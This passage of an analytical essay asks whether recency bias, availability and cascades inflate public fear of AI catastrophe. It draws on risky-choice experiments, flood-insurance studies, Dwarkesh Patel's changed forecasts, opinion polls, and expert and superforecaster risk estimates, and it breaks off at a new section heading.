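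Size alone doesn't seem to be the threshold. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is about five fourfold steps, each at least as large as the increase in size from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but no single step produced a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that AI still lacks some other piece, such as long-term memory, and that the jump will come when someone supplies it, but the history of apes can't settle whether that piece exists.

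### Applying the record to a new case

The historical base rate for jumps depends heavily on the unit used. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which implies a 1 percent chance that a single AI trend will have one in the next decade. It also found that 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. If AI sets ten records a year, the chance over the decade becomes 76 percent. Neither number is a sensible forecast, especially as a 100-year jump in AI is barely conceivable. They differ because the first is based on time and the second on progress, which is also why deBoer and Alexander disagreed about how special the present is.

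The choice of measure is just as debatable. A historian can make the atomic bomb look like a break with all of history by plotting energy, or like a modest change by plotting the cost of a ton of explosive power. A critic in the *Observed patterns* debate complains that people pick the measure and the time window to fit the story they want. AI forecasters can avoid this by choosing a measure of harm before looking at the curve and stating it with the forecast.

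Past jumps are more useful as a guide to what to watch. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes them either to few people working on the problem, as with early flight, or to a technology that couldn't work at all until every part was in place, as with the nuclear bomb. The enormous effort going into AI makes the first cause unlikely for general capability, so the main thing to look for is missing parts.

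Some of these jumps were predictable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must leave the atmosphere at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and Grace notes that anyone who plotted both could have foreseen that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range. The fastest delivery between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone who tracked only the record for crossing the ocean would have had no warning, because rockets didn't appear in it until they could cross. The equivalent for AI would be to test each part of a dangerous task separately, including the parts a model can already do, instead of waiting for a model that can do the whole task.

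## Experiments and field studies on recency and rare dangers

Psychologists have studied whether people exaggerate danger through experiments in which students face small losses. In these experiments, people who rely on recent events mostly become too relaxed about rare disasters. The argument that recency bias inflates public fear of AI requires the opposite effect.

### Reading the odds or sampling them

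Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Each student faced three of six pairs. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen (decisions from description). The other half saw only two buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button (decisions from experience). They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

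In one pair of options, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who sampled the outcomes.

The samplers neglected rare prizes too, so recklessness alone doesn't explain their choices. Given a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 or a 25 percent chance of winning 3, 64 percent of the readers chose the chance at 32, compared with 12 percent of the samplers. Across the six pairs, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare events too little weight.

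Small samples explain much of this. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an event with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven draws 48 percent of the time. When students chose between a sure loss of 3 and a chance of losing 32, all 12 who had seen the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

People who rely on their most recent observations shrink an already small sample. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, then used the average payoffs in each half to predict the student's final choice. The later half predicted 75 percent of choices and the earlier half 59 percent. If someone draws 15 times from a gamble, an outcome with a 10 percent chance on each draw has a 21 percent chance of never appearing, but a 59 percent chance of being absent from the last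 five draws. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so people who favour recent evidence will usually give it too little weight.

Later work confirmed the gap between description and experience but weakened the case for recency as its cause. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly vanished when both were risky. Recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, and not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Where it did appear, later draws predicted only four to eight points more of the choices than earlier ones. One possible reason for this pattern is that people stop once a run of draws has convinced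 them, in which case the last draws would match the choice even if people weighed every draw equally.

In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev describes a pattern that simple recency can't explain. In repeated choices, people were least likely to avoid a gamble about three rounds after it had produced a rare large loss, and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds after. Erev thinks people look for similar situations in their past, and find few that resemble the aftermath of a large loss.

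Part of the gap may also be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, imagine a manager who has watched five firms launch a new product and seen one succeed. Launching it is worthwhile if the true success rate is above 16.7 percent. The observed rate is 20 percent, but with only five cases there is still a 26 percent chance that the true rate is below 16.7 percent. A manager who knew the rate was exactly 20 percent would not have this doubt, so the two could reasonably choose differently. In two experiments, some people read a written record of the draws instead of sampling for themselves. They gave rare events less weight than people who read exact probabilities, but more than people who sampled. Uncertainty about the odds therefore accounts for some of the gap, and the experience of sampling accounts for the rest.

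### Flood insurance

A person can easily live a lifetime without experiencing a rare event. According to a formula in Erev's paper, most runs of fewer than ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p) trials don't include an event that has probability p on each trial. For a flood with a 1 percent chance each year, that is about 69 years.

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance. The federal government sets the prices by flood zone and doesn't raise them after a flood, so a change in purchases after a flood is a fair measure of how much worry has changed. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked purchases over 18 years that included 643 large regional floods. Insurance coverage in flooded communities rose by up to 9 percent and then steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

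Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found a similar pattern in places where insurance is voluntary. Coverage rose by 7 percent in the year after a flood disaster, but the effect was gone after five years. It faded faster in inland states and was larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

Most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood should barely change residents' estimates of the risk. Gallagher simulated homeowners who learned correctly from 50 years of floods, and their estimates didn't follow the observed spike and decline. A shorter memory would produce that pattern. Suppose one resident knows that a town has had 10 floods in 50 years, and another has lived there for five years and seen one. Both put the yearly chance at 20 percent. If it floods the next year, the first resident's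 estimate rises to 22 percent (11 floods in 51 years) and the newcomer's to 33 percent (2 in 6). After nine more years without a flood, their estimates fall to 18 and 13 percent.

Newcomers reason correctly but have less information. Gallagher found some support for this explanation, because insurance coverage returned to normal faster in communities with growing populations. But community totals can't distinguish it from two other explanations, since the curve would look similar if long-time residents forgot old floods or if people judged the risk by how easily they could picture a flood.

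The effect of television news is harder to explain as learning. Communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had increased their insurance coverage by about a third as much as the flooded communities did, and the increase lasted six years. Local news in markets with a flood ran about three times as many flood stories as in markets without one. Homeowners responded just as strongly when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own, even though its flood was then weaker evidence of their own risk. News of an AI accident could similarly alarm people whose own exposure is unchanged.

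None of this shows that the homeowners worried too much. According to Gallagher, the prevailing view among economists is that too few people buy flood insurance, and Choi and colleagues cite estimates that more than two thirds of exposed properties have none. If worry starts too low, a spike can bring it closer to the right level, although Gallagher grants that some homeowners may briefly buy too much insurance.

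The floods also illustrate how experience can limit what people prepare for. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a 1962 study by Robert Kates, which described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst flood they had recently lived through as the largest loss worth worrying about. People who used that standard would never prepare for human extinction, because nobody has lived through it. Yudkowsky has an interest in this conclusion because he expects AI to cause human extinction, but Kates was writing about floods.

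### How quickly a worry fades

A simple model of recency gives the latest period a fixed weight, here 0.1:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest period,

where the latest period counts as 1 if the disaster happened and 0 if it didn't. Each quiet period multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so after 20 of them it is down to 0.9^20, or 12 percent, of its starting value. Someone who began by putting the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent would end at 1.2 percent.

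Some decline is reasonable. If the starting estimate was worth ten years of evidence, weighing every year equally would lower it from one disaster in 10 years to one in 30, or 3.3 percent. Recency bias makes the estimate fall too far. The biased estimate keeps falling by a tenth every year, while the equal-weight estimate falls more and more slowly.

The model can also produce too much fear, but only after a disaster. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 2 percent and the estimate starts there. A disaster raises the estimate to 11.8 percent, and it takes 17 quiet years to fall below 2 percent. Averaged over many centuries, the estimate would be right, but it would be too low in about seven years out of ten.

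Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe that threatened humanity, so people have experienced only years without one. Strict recency bias therefore lowers their fear of it. Smaller AI incidents could raise that fear if people treat each one as a partial example of such a catastrophe, but the fear would then depend on how similar they think the incidents are to one.

### Disasters people have only read about

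The recency-bias argument therefore needs another mechanism, and one candidate is that people tend to give too much weight to rare losses they read about. Everyone who fears an AI catastrophe has only read or heard about one. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Erev describes, 80 percent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, though the two are equal on average.

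Experience can quickly undo a fear of rare losses that comes from description. In a later experiment, people chose between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. They took the gamble 49 percent of the time before they saw any results, and 65 percent of the time after five rounds with feedback. People can't get such feedback about extinction, so a fear of it that came from description could last.

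Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular injection, while a doctor has given it to many children and seen almost no trouble. Daily users of AI may differ in the same way from people who only read about it. Unlike the doctor, though, these users have no experience of the danger, because today's systems may lack the abilities that would cause it.

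These experiments measure how heavily a stated probability counts in a choice, and Hertwig and colleagues stress that these weights are not people's estimates of the probability. Overweighting could lead someone to pay too much for protection against a 1 percent risk, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think the risk is 10 percent.

### The availability heuristic

People who aren't given the odds of an event must estimate them. Under the availability heuristic, they judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study that counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. Readers' errors about how often people die of various causes correlated with the newspapers' coverage at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of that correlation could arise because editors print what readers already fear.

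Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply the heuristic to AI and find that it could make AI seem either more or less dangerous. Films may have either effect, depending on whether they show killer robots or flatter the technology. Headlines about extinction and companies' assurances that their products are well tested may both persuade people through repetition, regardless of the evidence. People also can't remember a human extinction, so they may underrate any new way of causing one. The paper reviews research on other subjects and proposes experiments on AI, so it doesn't settle which of these effects is larger.

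One experiment counts against Hanson's idea that people fear AI because they can imagine so many ways for it to go wrong. Participants could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red marbles, which has a 52 percent chance, or on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90 percent, which has a 48 percent chance. They consistently bet on the seven in a row, which suggests that people underestimate how often at least one of several unlikely things happens. If people reason about AI in the same way, a long list of possible disasters would probably worry them less than it should.

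### Fear that spreads

A vivid example can spread from one person to many through an availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*). The more often people express a belief, the more plausible it seems, which leads still more people to express it. People go along partly because they learn from what others appear to believe, and partly because disagreeing could hurt their social standing. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can set off a cascade on purpose. One of the paper's examples is the American scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

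A cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and each person has private evidence that is correct 60 percent of the time. People announce their opinions in turn, and anyone who is undecided follows their own evidence. If the first two people say "dangerous", the odds of danger are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. A third person whose own evidence points to safety divides these odds by 1.5, which still leaves 1.5 to 1 in favour of danger, and so says "dangerous" too. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. Even if a thousand people end up agreeing, their opinions reflect the evidence of only the first two, and the chance of danger is still 69 percent.

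The first two speakers start this false alarm 16 percent of the time if the technology is harmless, and they start a false reassurance equally often if it is dangerous. So cascades don't by themselves inflate fear on average, and a calm public may be no better informed than a frightened one. Activists could skew this by starting cascades on purpose, but so could companies with something to sell.

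The theory has mostly appealed to people who think the public worries too much. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep people alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein hold that such campaigns sometimes benefit and sometimes harm society. They propose shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to a database of scientific findings on risks, which would help against either kind of cascade.

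Availability may also determine which side of a decision people see as risky. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, points out that every precaution creates risks of its own, so a rule of always being cautious gives no guidance until some risks stand out. For example, delaying AI could prevent a disaster or postpone a cure, and a person who can picture only one of these outcomes will think the cautious choice is obvious.

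### Extending a steep line

Recency bias can raise fear if the recent events are advances in capability instead of quiet years. Someone might assume that the pace of the last few months will continue. The length of task that AI can complete would grow about 13-fold in two years at METR's doubling time for models released since 2019, but nearly 300-fold at the faster doubling time since 2024.

Favouring the recent figure isn't necessarily a bias, because old data go out of date. Suppose a rate drifts at random from one period to the next, and each measurement of it contains some random error. The best weight w for the newest measurement then satisfies

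w² ÷ (1 − w) = variance of the drift ÷ variance of the error.

If this ratio is about 0.011, the best weight is 0.1, as in the model of fading worry. If it is 1, the best weight is 0.62. When the rate never changes, the weight should shrink towards zero as measurements accumulate. Continuing to favour recent results is therefore a mistake with a fixed gamble but good practice with a technology whose pace keeps changing. Erev suspects that people in the gambling experiments go wrong because they are too ready to believe the odds are changing.

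Exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend an accelerating curve as if it were closer to a straight line, reduces alarm. METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 3 hours in August 2025 to 12 in February 2026. Someone who expected another 9 hours every six months would predict 30 hours by February 2027, while someone who expected it to keep quadrupling would predict 192. Even the slower long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, gives about 44 hours, so someone who extends only the latest burst of progress in a straight line can still end up below that trend.

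The evidence that people make this mistake about AI is mostly anecdotal. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his biggest surprise of the previous three years was how few people recognised how far AI had come. Amodei sells AI, so he isn't a neutral observer. In another of Patel's interviews, *Noam Brown*, the AI researcher says he never again wants to be in a position "where we underestimate the AI". These remarks, and the forecaster's low guess about METR's trend, are examples of people underestimating AI's capability. They don't measure how the public extrapolates from a trend, and a person can underestimate AI's progress while overestimating the harm it will do.

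### Bias or learning: Patel's change of forecast

Patel's views are a good test case because he has stated them in public for years. In July 2025 he gave a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Most of this change in his views happened within three months, during which AI solved many famous mathematical problems.

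A large change in someone's forecast after a dramatic quarter can reflect either recency bias or learning from important news. Which it is depends on how much more likely the news was under the new view than under the old one. Someone who puts the chance of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 at 15 percent would need evidence 8.5 times as likely if such AI is coming as if it isn't to justify moving to 60 percent, since (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 8.5.

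The mathematics alone probably falls short of that. AI could solve problems whose answers a computer can check and still be poor at most other work. The proofs might have had an 80 percent chance of appearing if such AI is coming by 2030 and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. In that case, the estimate should rise only from 15 to 22 percent.

Patel has seen this kind of inference fail before. In *Grant Sanderson*, a conversation with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, he recalled asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now agrees. Anyone who had taken the gold medal as a sign of general intelligence would have overreacted.

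His new argument is narrower. He grants that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well, because researchers can try many combinations of known ideas and quickly measure whether a model has improved. He therefore treats success in mathematics as evidence that AI could be good at AI research. If AI speeds up that research, the resulting models could improve at everything else.

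In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu's objection that choosing what to measure is most of the work in AI research. He replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and could add others, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one task have often worked on many, as with the transformer, which began as a tool for translation. The reply is convincing for text prediction, where the measure has guided progress for years, but less so for the rest, since METR's staff found that none of the tests AI models designed for them were useful.

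Patel also has evidence from inside the companies, most directly METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Two other figures are weaker evidence because they measure how much the companies use AI, and only indirectly how much faster it makes them. OpenAI's heaviest internal users went from using about $1,000 of AI coding a day to over $7,000 during the summer, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

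So Patel's change has a better basis than the response of the homeowners who reacted equally to relevant and irrelevant floods. He gives a reason why the news matters to the forecast, and critics can dispute that reason. Whether he moved too far is harder to judge from a single change. A forecaster who weighs evidence correctly and starts at 15 percent has at most a one-in-four chance (15 ÷ 60) of ever reaching 60 percent, so one such rise is unremarkable. If his estimate repeatedly fell back to 15 percent after a few quiet months and rose again after the next breakthrough, recency bias would be the likelier explanation.

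Recency also can't explain why people who have watched the same events disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They must have different starting assumptions or interpretations of the evidence.

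Roy-Stang and Davies recommend writing down predictions and the reasons for them in advance, because people who know an outcome tend to think they expected it. Erdil and Kokotajlo have done part of this for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

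## What surveys show about public fear of AI

Pollsters have asked people directly about AI for years, whereas the gambling experiments and flood studies did not involve AI. The poll results are relevant to two parts of the recency-bias argument: whether novelty makes people afraid of AI, and whether the public is more afraid than better-informed people are.

### How people rate hazards

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the psychometric approach, the usual method for studying fear of technology, in the 1970s and 1980s. They gave people a list of hazards, such as nuclear power, handguns and X-rays, and asked them to rate how new each one was, how well scientists understood it, how much control the people exposed to it had, and how many people it could kill at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical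 technique that replaces a group of correlated ratings with a single score.

Two scores captured most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles scored low. Dread better predicted how risky people considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Novelty therefore raises perceived risk, but it is part of the weaker predictor.

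Novelty also affects fear differently from recency bias, which makes fear follow recent events. A new and poorly understood hazard can frighten people before anything has happened, and should frighten them less as they get used to it.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control, though they take this description from earlier studies and did not measure it themselves. Their own results cast doubt on the idea that novelty explains most of the fear. They surveyed 5,255 American adults and sorted them into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered familiar driving hazards in its own community, such as speeding and drunk driving. Some fear of AI probably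 comes from people who worry about hazards in general, although respondents who give strong answers to every question would produce the same pattern.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, the corresponding figures are 63, 19 and 2 percent, with another 16 percent not sure. People can hold this view because they worry about jobs, schools or electricity bills, without fearing a catastrophe.

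Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question was about a possible threat, the result does not show that 73 percent expect AI to kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned about it.

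In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted that month. One might expect the reverse if novelty were the main source of fear, since people have always misused powerful tools, while a machine attacking people on its own would be new.

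In a Russian poll of 1,800 adults in November, 59 percent considered fears that AI could escape human control definitely or probably justified, and 31 percent considered them exaggerated (Komsomolskaya Pravda, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 2026).

Repeated polls are more useful for separating novelty from recency. In June Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. More concerned than excited were 52 percent, and only 9 percent were more excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned in each year:

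| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT introduced millions of people to AI. Concern then stayed at the same level for the next three years, even though AI improved enormously. Neither novelty nor recency bias predicts this very well, because fear caused by novelty should have faded as people got used to AI, and fear caused by recency bias should have risen and fallen with the news.

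But the steady average hides opposite changes among age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), the share of under-30s who were more concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent. The result also depends on the question. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

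Dramatic news has had a limited effect on general attitudes toward AI. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, but it found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly changed since March. Opinion on more concrete issues can change quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, 1,241 of whom took part in both. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error.

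### Concern is not the same as priority

About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Because respondents can rate every item as important, these answers don't show which items matter most to them, as a ranking would.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they see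 this as an obstacle. They attribute it partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to exponential growth bias, both of which would make fear of extinction too weak.

The survey dates from June 2025, and AI may have moved up the list since then. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is only weak evidence that it has, because respondents rated each fear separately instead of choosing between them. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that in April 2026, the first year in which Chapman asked specifically about AI, harm to politics from AI ranked third among all fears and harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh. Chapman based the ranking on how many of its 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid of each. AI's effect on politics scored 51.9 percent and the serious illness of a loved one scored 51.8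 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. If people had to choose between the two, probably few would say they feared AI's effect on politics more.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

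The headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses, and the headlines did not displace those worries. This is evidence against the idea that the public is fixated on the worst outcome. It is weaker evidence about whether fear of extinction is too high, because someone who sees a 50 percent chance of losing their job and a 5 percent chance of extinction may worry more about the job and still overestimate the risk of extinction. The rise in fear after only a few headlines fits the availability heuristic.

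A longer and more personal warning had a larger effect on some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20 to 40 percent.

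About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose by 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
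| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people. The larger rise among newcomers is not by itself a sign of bias, since an hour of argument is a large share of everything they have heard on the subject, just as one flood is a large share of a new resident's experience. The upward direction is a little more suspicious, because everyone knew from the book's title which side Soares would take. People who allowed for that correctly should have been about as likely to leave unimpressed as persuaded. Either his arguments were better than they expected, or some of them deferred too much to him.

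The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no control group that answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, or that heard a talk by a sceptic. The audience had also chosen to attend the talk, and one of the two researchers gave it. Before the event, newcomers and people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates, so unfamiliarity had not made the newcomers more afraid, at least among people who attend such talks.

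### The public, experts and forecasters

If public fear of AI is inflated, the public should be more afraid than people who know more about AI. Whether it is depends on the topic of the question.

The public worries more than experts do about everyday uses of AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short scenarios for the next ten years, chosen at random from a set of 71 that ranged from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". They used six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it a third as much. The two groups could therefore agree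 on how risky a scenario is and still disagree about whether they want it.

Experts are also more optimistic than the public about work. According to Pew figures cited by The Next Web (2026), 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public. Many AI experts make a living from the technology, which may affect their view of it. Nobody can check later which group's ratings between "low-risk" and "high-risk" were right, because such ratings are not predictions.

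The order reverses for large accidents. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public put the chance at 35 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

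On this question, the public is calmer than both the experts and the superforecasters. One possible reason is the mistake people made in the marble experiment, where they underestimated how often at least one of several unlikely things happens. The experts and superforecasters had several possible causes of a disaster in mind, including errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems, and the chance that at least one of them leads to a disaster grows over 25 years.

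The public's estimates of the risk of human extinction are much harder to pin down than its estimates for an event that kills 50 people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project, also surveyed the public. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent when the question was asked one way and about one in 15 million when it was asked another way. A critic could therefore cite the survey to argue that the public is either alarmist or complacent.

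### Why experts are a weak yardstick

Experts' own probability estimates for the worst outcomes vary almost as much. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 people estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. It also notes that people mean different things by doom, including extinction, a lesser catastrophe and a permanent loss of human control.

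Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

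| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept the figures for 2100 and consider only these two cases. One who thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance should put the risk at 4 percent, and one who thinks it has a 75 percent chance should put it at 8 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of two even though they agree on how dangerous a given AI system would be.

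Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the accuracy of the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant subjects were about equally accurate. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the median superforecaster had put at about 2 percent and the median specialist at 12 percent.

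More discussion has done little to settle disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how a group of sceptics and a group of worried forecasters tried in the spring of 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart, and the most useful evidence they could identify was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent.

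Who answers a survey also affects the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, acknowledges that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and that knowing a subject well does not make someone a good forecaster. Surveys of AI developers could have the opposite bias, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone may choose not to build it.

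Experts also respond to recent events. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent between the panel's first and eighth rounds. That shift may be a sound response to new evidence, as Patel's change of forecast may be. But expert estimates that move this much in a short time cannot show whether someone else's estimate is a few points too high.

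### Whether fear falls with use

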